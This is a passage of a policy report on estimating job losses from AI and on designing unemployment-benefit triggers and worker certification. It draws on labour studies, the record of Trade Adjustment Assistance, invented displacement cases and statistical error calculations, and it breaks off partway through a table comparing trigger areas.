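The remaining problem was that imports might also rise because Americans were buying more furniture from everyone, or because American factories were failing for unrelated reasons. The three economists therefore predicted the growth in US imports from the growth in Chinese sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries. A change in American tastes or bad management at an American factory would not increase Chinese sales in Germany or Japan. An increase common to all these countries was more likely to come from China, where factories were becoming more productive and gaining access to foreign markets. Using only that part of the increase, they attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

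Nobody records how much work AI does in each occupation, as customs officials record the value of furniture arriving from China. Language models also became available to office workers everywhere at once, whereas Chinese competition hit some industries and towns years before others. Comparing countries does not help much either, because other rich countries got the same models at the same time, along with rising interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic.

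Workers exposed to AI also differ from unexposed workers in pay and education. Anthropic found that just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more than those with no observed exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. A shock to well-paid, educated office workers that is unrelated to AI can therefore look like an effect of AI.

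Researchers can compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, but firms choose whether to adopt. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms adopting AI from 2017 to 2020 were larger and more productive than others, and that their employment and sales rose afterwards. Employment grew even in occupations that earlier research had classed as replaceable by AI. These firms may have grown because of AI, or adopted it because they expected to grow. They may also have taken business from competitors, and any layoffs there would not appear in the adopters' figures.

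Regional differences in AI use may also provide evidence. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. We would expect this pattern if AI caused the decline, but heavy-use states may differ from the others in many ways, including how much they gained from the pandemic technology boom.

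Economists still disagree about how many jobs were lost to trade with China, even though the data are much better than those for AI. Legislators who base a law on an estimate of job losses from AI should assume that the estimate will remain in dispute.

### What current studies find

Most recent studies agree that total employment has held up and that young people are finding it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI. They disagree about how much harder it has become and how much of the difficulty AI has caused.

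In the ADP records, employment for all ages rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The shortfall among young workers has grown from 15 percent in the July 2025 data to 19 percent. It comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in other jobs.

Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, and the March 2025 usage data show no similar decline in those where people mainly use AI as an assistant. This pattern is harder to explain by interest rates or remote work, and it is probably the study's best evidence that AI is at least part of the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their results as early indicators and say they do not estimate a causal effect.

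The bigger problem for a trigger is that a national survey shows a much smaller gap than the ADP data. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the relative fall was only 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 23 and 21 points. They conflict in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster.

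Recent changes to the Census Bureau's survey weights may explain some of the difference between the two sources. Large firms are also overrepresented among ADP's clients, and young workers missing from those clients' payrolls may have found jobs at smaller firms. A 10-point threshold would have been met in one source but missed by a wide margin in the other.

Massenkoff and McCrory studied unemployment because, they argue, it shows harm more directly than employment does. Using the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, they compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30 percent who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has changed little since ChatGPT's release, and the change is not statistically significant.

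That null result does not rule out AI having put several hundred thousand people out of work. Anthropic reports that the method could detect a relative increase in unemployment of roughly 1 percentage point, and the exposed group, a quarter of the US labour force, is about 43 million people. The excess in the invented example is also 1.0 point, so it would be at the edge of what the survey can detect. A doubling of unemployment in the exposed group, from 3 to 6 percent, should be easy to see.

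Massenkoff and McCrory found that the share of 22- to 25-year-olds starting a job in an AI-exposed occupation each month was 14 percent lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while hiring into unexposed occupations stayed steady. The result is barely statistically significant, and people who were not hired may have kept their existing jobs, taken other jobs or gone back to school.

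French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), a Banque de France post, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), it found that permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds have fallen since November 2022 by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, and that the gap shrinks with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

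Those contracts are not a count of jobs that AI has eliminated, because Bergeaud and colleagues also find that fewer contracts are ending, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. Suppose an insurer with 100 clerks normally replaces 20 leavers a year. If only 14 leave, it hires 14. Hiring falls by 30 percent, which leaves young people looking for their first job worse off, but the insurer still employs 100 clerks.

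Statistics Canada has found less evidence of job losses from AI. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations at all levels of exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for workers under 30, but also for people without a bachelor's degree, whom exposure scores do not usually rate as the most exposed. Some of the trends began before the new AI tools were widely available. For more recent trends, they could not separate AI's effect from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports similar findings from a newer study by the agency.

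Canada also shows why a fall in youth hiring is weak evidence of AI displacement by itself. *The Weakest Link*, from Canada's Centre for the Study of Living Standards (CSLS), attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and very little to layoffs. AI displacement might produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary slowdown in which firms neither hire nor fire. The Bank of Canada does find that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI are having increasing trouble finding work, which a count of layoffs would miss.

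The strongest evidence of little effect comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either and ruled out average effects larger than about 2 percent. Few other studies have data on which workers use AI. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems could do much less on their own, and records of people already in work cannot show whether employers stopped hiring beginners.

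In 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab examined whether the mix of occupations in the US economy was changing unusually fast and found that it was not. This is evidence against a large upheaval by that date, but not against smaller job losses concentrated among young people, who make up a small share of the workforce.

California's unemployment insurance (UI) claims are a new source of evidence that could suit a stabilizer particularly well. Hyman and colleagues at the California Policy Lab used them to track job loss related to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees. In the national payroll data, by contrast, layoffs do not explain the gap. Claims records cover people who have already lost a job and applied for help, which makes them a better fit for a benefit trigger than payroll totals,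 but they leave out graduates who never qualified for UI.

### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI measures only the difference between the two groups. If AI raised unemployment equally in both, the gap would not change and the estimated effect would be zero. Even when AI directly affects only exposed jobs, the estimate is likely to be too low, though by less, because displaced workers compete for other jobs and cut their spending, which raises unemployment among less exposed workers too.

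If, in the invented example, 130,000 of the unemployed people from less exposed occupations lost their jobs for these indirect reasons, they account for 0.1 points of the increase among the 130 million workers there. Without AI, unemployment in that group would have risen by only 0.9 points. The normal increase in exposed occupations would therefore have been 0.54 points, not 0.6, and AI's effect there would be 1.06 points, or 424,000 people. Adding the indirect losses brings the number of people AI has put out of work to 554,000, while the standard calculation still gives 400,000.

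New jobs can lead to an overestimate of the jobs lost to AI. If a boom in data centre construction gives work to unemployed electricians, unemployment falls in a less exposed occupation and the gap with more exposed occupations widens, even if no office worker has lost a job. Firms founded to take advantage of AI may also be hiring, but a payroll sample limited to established firms leaves them out. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI is still modest.

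Uncertainty about the total number of jobs created and destroyed matters less for a stabilizer than for an economic forecast. A displaced claims clerk needs an income even if employers are hiring electricians. The stabilizer's designer needs to know how many displaced people are still without work, and unemployment figures measure that more closely than job totals do.

Unemployment figures, however, are poor at capturing people who never enter an occupation. A graduate who has never worked has no last occupation to score for AI exposure, and she drops out of the figures if she stops looking for work. This may be why Massenkoff and McCrory found flat unemployment among young workers from exposed occupations even as fewer young people were starting jobs in those occupations.

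Payroll and hiring data can show that employers are hiring fewer people, but not whether the people they would have hired are unemployed, studying or working elsewhere. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest tracking recent graduates whose qualifications prepared them for exposed occupations. A statistical agency could do this by linking education records to earnings records and comparing each year's graduates with earlier graduates of the same courses. Graduates in accounting or programming would then count as exposed because of what they studied, even if no one had ever hired them.

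## Certifying which workers lost their jobs to AI

Labour statistics can give a rough total for AI displacement but cannot show which workers were displaced. A programme that reserves aid for these workers, as Senator Wyden's proposed Transition Wages would, therefore needs officials to certify them case by case. The longest trial of certification is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Congress created it in 1962 and let the authority to certify new groups lapse in 2022.

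### How a petition worked

A TAA case began with a petition on behalf of a group of workers at one firm. Two of the workers could file it, and so could their employer, their union, a state workforce official or the operator of a local job centre. States filed about four-fifths of petitions, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program* (2022). A petition could not cover layoffs that happened more than a year before it was filed.

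Investigators at the department then sent the employer a confidential questionnaire about its sales, output, staffing and imports. They also asked which customers were buying less, and surveyed those customers to find out whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. The department could subpoena a company that refused to answer.

For a group hurt by imports, the investigators had to establish four facts:

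- The firm had laid off workers or was threatening to.
- Its sales or production had fallen.
- Imports of the same or directly competing goods or services had increased.
- The increase had "contributed importantly" both to the layoffs and to the fall in sales or production.

The statute defined that phrase as a cause that is important but not necessarily more important than any other. In a hypothetical case, a furniture factory cuts 100 jobs, 40 because customers switched to imports and 60 because of a housing slump. Imports could still count as an important cause, and the certification would cover all 100 workers. A group could also qualify because its employer had moved the work abroad, or because the firm supplied another company whose workers were already certified.

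The law gave the U.S. Department of Labor 40 days to decide on a petition, down from 60 before 2002, but some decisions came much faster. The department's public register, *Search Trade Adjustment Assistance Petitions*, lists a petition that the state filed on May 31, 2022, for workers at TE Connectivity in Andover, Minnesota. The department approved it 16 days later. The approval covered layoffs between May 2021 and June 2024, so one decision could serve people who had lost their jobs a year earlier and others who would lose them two years later.

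After the department certified a petition, the state obtained a list of the workers and told them they could apply. Each worker then had to meet further conditions for each benefit. If the department denied a petition, the workers had 30 days to request reconsideration and 60 days to challenge a final decision in the US Court of International Trade.

Workers who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) could receive far more than regular unemployment insurance (UI). The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes the main benefits. The programme paid for retraining, and workers who enrolled in it kept receiving their weekly UI amount after their UI ran out, for up to 130 weeks in all. Workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could get wage insurance. Until the start of 2022, a tax credit covered 72.5 percent of health insurance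 premiums. According to The Century Foundation, TAA spent an average of $13,623 per participant on training, while the ordinary federal programme for dislocated workers spent $2,861. About half of participants received training in fiscal year 2021, for an average of 443 days.

### Approvals, delays and reach

The approval rate for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) depended heavily on who was running the programme. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, recounts that officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in its first six years. Congress loosened the legal test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers from 1975 to 1981. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line, even though workers were still losing jobs to imports.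 A benefit trigger based on the number of certified workers would have swung just as sharply.

The final years were steadier:

| Fiscal year | Petitions filed | Certified | Denied | Workers certified | Median days to process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,091 | 848 | 226 | 95,505 | 69 |
| 2018 | 1,279 | 906 | 213 | 77,745 | 50 |
| 2019 | 1,353 | 804 | 315 | 90,305 | 61 |
| 2020 | 1,245 | 772 | 301 | 96,202 | 80 |
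| 2021 | 731 | 801 | 217 | 107,454 | 83 |

Over the five years, the department approved about three-quarters of the petitions it decided. In each year, at least half of all cases took longer than the 40 days allowed. Denials took longer than cases overall, with a median of 153 days in 2021. These times exclude the period before anyone filed a petition, and Leibenluft notes that workers often waited months or years between a layoff and their first TAA services.

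The U.S. Department of Labor attributes part of the 2021 drop in petitions to states moving their TAA staff to handle the surge in pandemic UI claims. It adds that firms probably blamed their troubles on the pandemic, even where foreign trade had contributed, and so did not file. If AI displaced many workers during a recession, states could again reassign staff and firms could blame the recession instead of AI, which would slow certification when the most people needed it.

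TAA also reached too few people. Leibenluft cites an estimate by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that Chinese competition cost as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, including those hurt by imports from countries other than China. Fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

Service jobs were particularly difficult to certify because Congress had written the law for factories. In the early 2000s the department turned down programmers whose work had moved abroad, because the statute required an "article" and, in the department's view, software sent electronically was not one. It changed this policy in 2006, after the Court of International Trade repeatedly sent such cases back. Congress first made service workers in general eligible in 2009.

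By 2021, the department was approving petitions from professional and technical services about as often as those from manufacturing (82 percent and 83 percent of those it decided). It approved only 52 percent from administrative and support services, the category that includes contract call centres. In July 2021 a cutback that Congress had scheduled years earlier excluded service workers again. That probably explains why the department denied three petitions for workers at the accounting firm KPMG in June 2022.

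On July 1, 2022, the U.S. Department of Labor lost its power to investigate or certify new groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Workers already covered by a certification could not get benefits either if they were laid off after June, among them about 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee. Petitions kept arriving, and in April 2024 the department had 669 that it could not process, covering an estimated 103,518 workers. By March 2025 it had 1,147, covering 192,296 workers, according to its report *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). No one has established how many of those workers would have qualified.

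### Whether the aid helped

According to the Office of Management and Budget, 76.7 percent of participants in fiscal year 2023 found work within six months of leaving the programme, and they earned 106.5 percent of their old pay. These figures have no comparison group, so they don't separate the programme's effect from the recovery some participants would have made without help.

In a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers. After four years, the participants had nearly caught up with the other group in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the time they spent in training. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Leibenluft points out that four years may be too short to judge retraining, that the period included the Great Recession, and that the two groups may have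 differed in ways the data did not record.

In 2018, the economist Benjamin Hyman estimated the effect of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) by comparing similar workers whose petitions went to lenient or strict investigators. Some investigators approved far more petitions from the same industry than others did, and which investigator handled a petition had little to do with the workers named in it. Using 20 years of Census Bureau data, Hyman found that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short.

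Hyman's study is more convincing, but it measures the effect only on workers whose petitions could be approved or denied depending on the investigator. His method also depends on a flaw in certification, which is that two groups with equally good cases could get different decisions.

The result may not fully apply to AI. In 2021, new participants had a median age of 51, and only 19 percent had a bachelor's degree or higher. The workers most exposed to AI are much better educated, and a year of vocational training may do less for a programmer than it did for a machinist.

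### What changes when the cause is AI

In most cases, the Department of Labor relied on what companies told it when certifying workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), so the lack of customs-style records for AI use matters less than it first appears. Investigators could check a factory's account against customs records, but only 1.7 percent of workers certified in 2021 qualified because total imports of a product had risen. About 11 percent qualified because their employer's customers were importing goods, and about 55 percent because the employer itself had moved the work abroad.

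The bigger difference is that moving work abroad is a distinct event. When a job ends in Ohio and a similar one begins in Mexico, an investigator can establish when and where the work moved. AI might instead take over a third of each clerk's tasks in two departments, and six months later the company might merge the departments and dismiss 30 people. Its personnel records would show a reorganization and its software logs would show heavy use of AI, but neither would show whether the AI led to the dismissals. Even the managers may not know how many people they would have kept without the software.

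### Attempts to extend TAA to automation

Senate Democrats tried to add automation to TAA before the current wave of AI. The *TAA for Automation Act of 2018* (LegiScan, 2018) went to the Finance Committee in May of that year. To support extending aid, *Peters, Donnelly, Gillibrand Introduce Bill to Help Workers Who Lose Their Jobs* (Office of Senator Gary Peters) cites a Ball State University report that blamed automation for more than 85 percent of recent manufacturing job losses. Autor, Dorn and Hanson had attributed about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs to China. The periods differ, but the two shares add up to more than 100 percent, and investigators would have had to decide individual cases despite that disagreement.

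Peters and three colleagues tried again with the *TAA for Automation Act of 2019* (U.S. Congress, 2019), which died in committee, according to LegiScan. It defined automation as "using technology to produce a good or service previously produced by human work". Workers would have qualified if automation had contributed importantly to their layoffs and either their firm had shifted from using them to methods "primarily utilizing automation", or the firm's sales or production had fallen while the use of automation to produce competing goods or services had grown.

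The definition is broad enough to include a self-service till, but the word "primarily" might exclude an insurer whose remaining clerks check everything the AI drafts. Unlike the rules for trade cases, the bill did not let a supplier qualify merely by having sold to a firm that automated. It would have taken effect two years after passage, so even if Congress had passed it at once, it would have operated for only about six months before TAA lapsed.

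Other proposals are less specific. Curnin, Heintze and Johnson (2021), in *Making the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Work for the New Economy*, called for a combined trade and technology programme with a new training platform. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring automation assistance that could grow with the effects on jobs. In April 2025 twelve senators introduced a bill to revive TAA through 2031 (Office of Senator John Fetterman, *Fetterman, Colleagues Push to Revive Successful Program and Defend American Workers*, 2025).

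### A possible AI test

The 2019 bill is a reasonable base for a test written for AI. A group of workers could qualify if all of the following were true (the percentages are only illustrations):

1. Their employer had laid them off or given them notice.
2. Either their employer had begun using AI, within the previous two years, for tasks that had taken up at least a quarter of their working time, or the employer's sales had fallen and at least half of the fall came from customers who now had AI do the same work, through another supplier or on their own.
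3. That use of AI had contributed importantly to the layoffs, in the sense that TAA gave the phrase.

An investigator could ask for software contracts, usage logs, staffing plans, and the volume of work before and after. Workers could also supply evidence, since they usually know which of their tasks the software took over. The test requires AI that is already in use, so workers whose employer dismissed them because it expected AI to do their work later would have to wait until it did. They need help just as much while they wait, but without this condition an employer's prediction would be enough to qualify them.

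The following three cases are invented.

A retailer's support centre employs 200 agents, who each handle 500 customer contacts a month. Contacts fall by 10 percent, from 100,000 to 90,000, and a new chatbot resolves half of those that remain. The retailer now needs 90 agents and dismisses 110. If the calculation applies the fall in contacts first, the fall accounts for 20 of the lost jobs and the chatbot for 90. If it applies the chatbot first, the chatbot accounts for 100 and the fall for 10.

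The group qualifies either way. The order of counting could decide whether an aggregate trigger fires, but it rarely matters for certification, because AI only has to be an important cause. The certification also covers the 10 to 20 agents who would have lost their jobs anyway, without anyone having to identify them. The case would be harder if the retailer had also moved its night shift to the Philippines that month. The investigator would then have to decide whether the night shift was a separate group, which could determine whether its members received anything.

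Suppose a software firm with 300 developers normally hires 20 graduates a year, but now hires none because its AI tools write the routine code. Even if the chief executive says publicly that AI is the reason, no one can file a petition, because no one has lost a job. Relaxing the first condition would not help much. If 1,000 people applied for the 20 places last year, an investigator could not tell which 20 would have been hired this year. Certification therefore does not suit these graduates, but a benefit such as the Jobseeker Allowance in the 2025 Senate bill would reach them without it.

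Suppose a translation agency with 40 employees gets half its income from one publisher. The publisher moves to a competitor that uses AI and charges 40 percent less, and the agency dismisses 18 translators. The agency itself uses no AI, so its records show only a lost contract.

These translators should qualify under the second half of condition 2, but they would have trouble proving it. In an import case, the publisher could say that it now bought from abroad, which would be almost enough proof. Here the publisher may know only that the competitor charges less. The competitor might be using AI, paying its translators less or selling at a loss to win business. It has no reason to help and may regard its methods as a trade secret, so the investigator would probably need a subpoena to get an answer. A legal presumption would be quicker. If the price had dropped sharply and AI was already common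 in that line of work, the law could treat AI as the cause unless someone showed otherwise.

### Dropping or simplifying the causal test

The European Union runs a similar fund and no longer requires proof of what caused the layoffs. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund began in 2007 for workers who lost jobs because of major changes in world trade, and from 2009 it also accepted layoffs caused by the financial crisis. National governments applying for money had to demonstrate the link. Since 2021 they can apply after any large restructuring, including one due to automation. The EU said it made the change because it had become increasingly difficult to single out one factor behind a job loss.

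The fund still requires a minimum number of lost jobs, generally 200 (originally 1,000) within four months at one company and its suppliers, or across one region. The retailer's 110 agents would fall short unless other layoffs nearby brought the total to 200, and the 18 translators would almost certainly get nothing. The fund is also slow, because the European Commission, the Parliament and the member states' governments all take part in approving a payment, not because of any need to prove what caused the layoffs. In 2013 the EU's auditors found that approval took most of a year on average.

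Leibenluft argues that TAA officials put more effort into keeping the wrong workers out than into getting the right ones in, and that an AI programme should err towards including too many. He thinks most help should be available to all displaced workers, with targeted aid as a supplement. He finds it perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more help than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

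Where targeted aid remains, Leibenluft would replace most investigations with presumptions. The government could list occupations at high risk from AI, and anyone who lost a job in one of them would qualify automatically. If the list included support agents and translators, those in the invented cases would get help without anyone examining a contract or a usage log. Some people who lost their jobs for other reasons would also qualify. The junior developers would still not qualify, because they had not lost a job.

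Dunn, a Harvard law student, suggests that states enrol workers automatically when their employer files a mass-layoff notice. This would be even faster, because the notice usually comes before the layoff. It would cover the 110 support agents but not the translators, whose agency is too small to have to file a notice under federal or New York law.

Leibenluft would also limit how many days after a layoff officials could take to approve aid. TAA had a deadline, but the department often missed it without penalty. A new law could start aid automatically if officials had not decided within, say, 30 days, and let workers keep what they had received even if officials later ruled against them.

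## Setting thresholds, coverage and the rule for switching off

Certification determines which workers qualify for aid. An automatic stabilizer also needs a rule for when and where benefits expand and when the expansion ends. An agency must be able to apply that rule to a published statistic without using its own judgment.

### From a measure to a rule

If a law ties benefits to the unemployment rate, it must say whether they depend on the rate's level or on how far it has risen. A level test is met for as long as unemployment is high, but it is met late when unemployment starts low. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber note in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that the national rate did not cross 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months into the recession. A test based on the rise is met sooner, but it is no longer met once unemployment has stayed at the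 higher rate for a year or so.

The averaging period matters because the household survey is small. A net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, according to the *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote for Congress. Averaging over three months reduces this noise but adds delay. If the rate jumps by 3 points and stays there, the average rises by 1 point in the first month and reaches the full 3 points in the third.

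Payroll figures come from a much larger survey, but they change after publication. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows the September 2026 job gain falling from 60,000 in one monthly release to 3,000 in the next. In the Government Accountability Office's *Stakeholders Said Jobs Report Generally Meets Their Needs* (2026), experts said that occasional large revisions make the data less useful for timely decisions.

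A law can also set minimum durations. Under Senator Schatz's reported plan, unemployment would have to exceed 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters. This would prevent a response to a single unusual quarter, but at least six months would pass before any help began. Under Extended Benefits (EB), a state that triggers off cannot start a new benefit period for 13 weeks. The 2025 Senate bill would abolish that wait, according to the Office of Sen. Bennet.

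If benefits start and stop at the same unemployment rate, they will switch on and off repeatedly in a state hovering around that rate, so a drafter might start them at 5.5 percent and end them at 5.0. The law must also specify what happens to people who are partway through their benefits when the program switches off. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues call it a "hard landing" if claimants lose their remaining weeks at once, as they do under Extended Benefits (EB), and a "soft landing" if they keep some or all of them. Congress produced an extremely hard landing in January 2014, when the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none.

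### False alarms and missed alarms

A lower threshold brings help sooner but, as Gruber told Dizikes, risks paying for a downturn that never comes. The earlier start mainly helps people who had already been out of work for a long time when the recession began.

A drafter can make the tradeoff explicit. Let p be the probability, given the latest reading, that a damaging rise in unemployment is under way. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the harm done by a missed one. Paying is worthwhile when

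p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

Suppose that starting extra weeks of unemployment insurance (UI) on a false alarm would waste $1 billion, and failing to start them when they are needed would do $4 billion of harm. The extra weeks should then start once the probability passes 20 percent. If payments to every household would waste $60 billion in a false alarm and prevent $60 billion of harm in a real recession, they should start only once it passes 50 percent. Nobody can measure M precisely, but the formula shows why one law might reasonably start extra weeks of UI on a weak signal and hold back more expensive payments until the signal is strong.

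The cost of a false alarm also depends on whether longer benefits keep people from taking jobs. Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. The effect could be larger when vacancies are plentiful, as they might be in a false alarm.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated 18 combinations of triggers, tiers and landings over 2001 to 2015. Adding an early trigger based on the Sahm rule never shifted benefits toward weaker labour markets on average, because the rule can fire when unemployment is very low and only starting to rise. Congress's own extensions went to weaker labour markets than automatic extensions of similar cost would have.

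That is a real drawback of acting early, but this measure counts any benefit paid before unemployment is high as poorly targeted, even though an early trigger is meant to pay benefits then. The measure also leaves out the problems caused by waiting for Congress, such as lapses in emergency benefits, which happened seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021.

AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, is much more critical of automatic triggers. It concluded that a leading proposal would have greatly increased the amount and duration of benefits in the past two recessions. The simulations that found little or no extra cost tested a different set of rules, so the disagreement is probably less about automation than about how generous the thresholds and tiers are.

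A threshold that detects one pattern of job loss can miss another. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that the Sahm rule, with the threshold of 0.5 percentage points used in the United States, identifies only 4 of 11 Japanese recessions. Job losses from AI might also follow a different pattern from those in past American recessions, so triggers are worth testing on hypothetical patterns too.

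### A slow climb

Suppose national unemployment starts at 4.0 percent and rises by 0.04 points every month for five years, reaching 6.4 percent. In today's labour force, that would put about 4.1 million more people out of work. The three-month average rises at the same pace, and its lowest value in the previous 12 months is always the one from exactly a year earlier. The Sahm reading therefore levels off at

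12 × 0.04 = 0.48 points,

and the rule never fires.

This assumes unrounded data. With rates rounded to one decimal place, as the Bureau publishes them, the reading would reach 0.50 in month 14 and the rounding would trigger the rule. If unemployment rose by 0.03 points a month instead, the reading would settle at about 0.36, too low for rounding to push it over the threshold.

Level tests do better but respond slowly. The 5.5 percent test in the 2025 bill would start benefits in month 39, and EB's optional 6.5 percent trigger would never start them. A drafter could keep a test of change but lengthen its lookback period, for instance by requiring a rise of 1.0 point above the lowest average of the past 36 months. That test would start benefits in month 26, but harmless drift would also trigger it more often, so it would need checking against several decades of data before use.

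### A jump that lasts

Suppose that unemployment in one state jumps from 4 to 7 percent in a single month and stays there. The state has adopted the optional EB trigger based on the total unemployment rate (TUR), which requires the rate to be at least 6.5 percent and at least 10 percent above its level in either of the two previous years.

| Month after the jump | Three-month average | 110% of average one year earlier | 110% of average two years earlier | Sahm reading for the state | EB |
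|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.0 | On |
| 15 | 7.0% | 7.7% | 4.4% | 0.0 | On |
| 27 | 7.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.0 | Off |

The Sahm reading returns to zero in month 15, and EB switches off in month 27. In both cases, only the comparison period has changed, because it now includes the bad months.

Under the 2025 bill, which has no look-back test, the state would offer 26 extra weeks of benefits for as long as unemployment stayed at 7 percent. The unemployment rate alone is not enough to choose between rules for switching off, because a steady 7 percent might mean that many people are losing jobs and finding new ones within weeks, or that the same people have been out of work for years.

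A falling unemployment rate is ambiguous too, because people may be leaving the labour force rather than finding work. Rainey reports that the US labour force shrank by a million in the year to November 2026. Some of those people may have retired or left the country, and others may have given up looking for work. An exit rule based only on the unemployment rate would treat all of these departures as recovery.

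### A noisy gap

An AI-specific trigger might instead use the gap in unemployment rates between workers in exposed occupations and everyone else. If it fired whenever that gap had widened by at least 0.5 percentage points, how often would it fire even if AI had no effect?

The answer depends on the size of the household survey. It covers 60,000 eligible households, the same number as in 1981, but its response rate, in percent, has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s over the last 15 years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 two decades ago. The survey therefore has around 12,300 respondents from the most exposed quarter of the labour force, about 43 million people, and around 36,600 from the other 128 million.

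Suppose the true unemployment rates are 3.0 percent in the exposed group and 4.3 percent in the other. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error in an estimated rate, is approximately

√[p(1 − p) / n],

where p is the rate and n the number of respondents. This gives 0.15 points for the exposed group and 0.11 for the rest. For the gap between them it is

√(0.15² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.19 points.

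The true figure is probably slightly higher, because the survey interviews several people in the same household and their situations are often similar. A sensible round number is therefore 0.2. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* gives a standard error of the same order, 0.13 points, for the unemployment rate of college graduates aged 25 and over when that rate was 2.8 percent.

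A trigger has to compare the gap with an earlier one, which has its own error. The Bureau interviews the same households several times over 16 months, and warns against using these standard errors for changes over less than 17 months. Using the same months two years earlier for the comparison would avoid this problem. The standard error of the change is then 0.2 × √2, or 0.28 points.

Averaging three months reduces the error, though by less than it would if each month had a fresh sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives an example for employment in which averaging reduces the error by 14 percent. Unemployment changes more from month to month, so the table assumes a 25 percent reduction. It also assumes that a three-year baseline has an error of only 0.05 points.

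| Comparison, with no real change in the gap | Standard error | Chance of firing in a given month | Expected months on in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed quarter, single months two years apart | 0.28 | 3.9% | 4.6 |
| Exposed quarter, three-month averages two years apart | 0.21 | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| Exposed quarter, three-month average against a three-year baseline | 0.16 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| One occupation of 3 million people, three-month averages two years apart | 0.77 | 26% | 31 |

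A trigger covering a quarter of the workforce is therefore usable if the law sets a good method for averaging the data. For an occupation of 3 million people, a 0.5-point threshold would barely distinguish real job losses from random variation in the data. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1 percent would require a threshold of about 1.8 points, which would miss many smaller losses.

Even the broad trigger can miss real displacement near its threshold. If AI had widened the gap by 0.7 points, or about 300,000 people, a trigger using three-month averages two years apart would stay off in about one month in six. If the gap had widened by exactly 0.5 points, the trigger would stay off half the time. All these odds account only for sampling error. A recession that hit office work unusually hard could move the gap much further than sampling error does.

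### National, state, local or occupational

Job losses that barely change the national unemployment rate can seriously harm a town. Suppose a support centre closes and 600 people lose their jobs. The unemployment rate would rise by 3 percentage points in a town with a labour force of 20,000, but by only 0.03 points in a state with a labour force of two million, which is too little for any survey to detect.

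| Area of the trigger | Speed | Noise | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Data usually arrive early the next month | Lowest | Workers in a badly hit state, town or occupation while the country does well |
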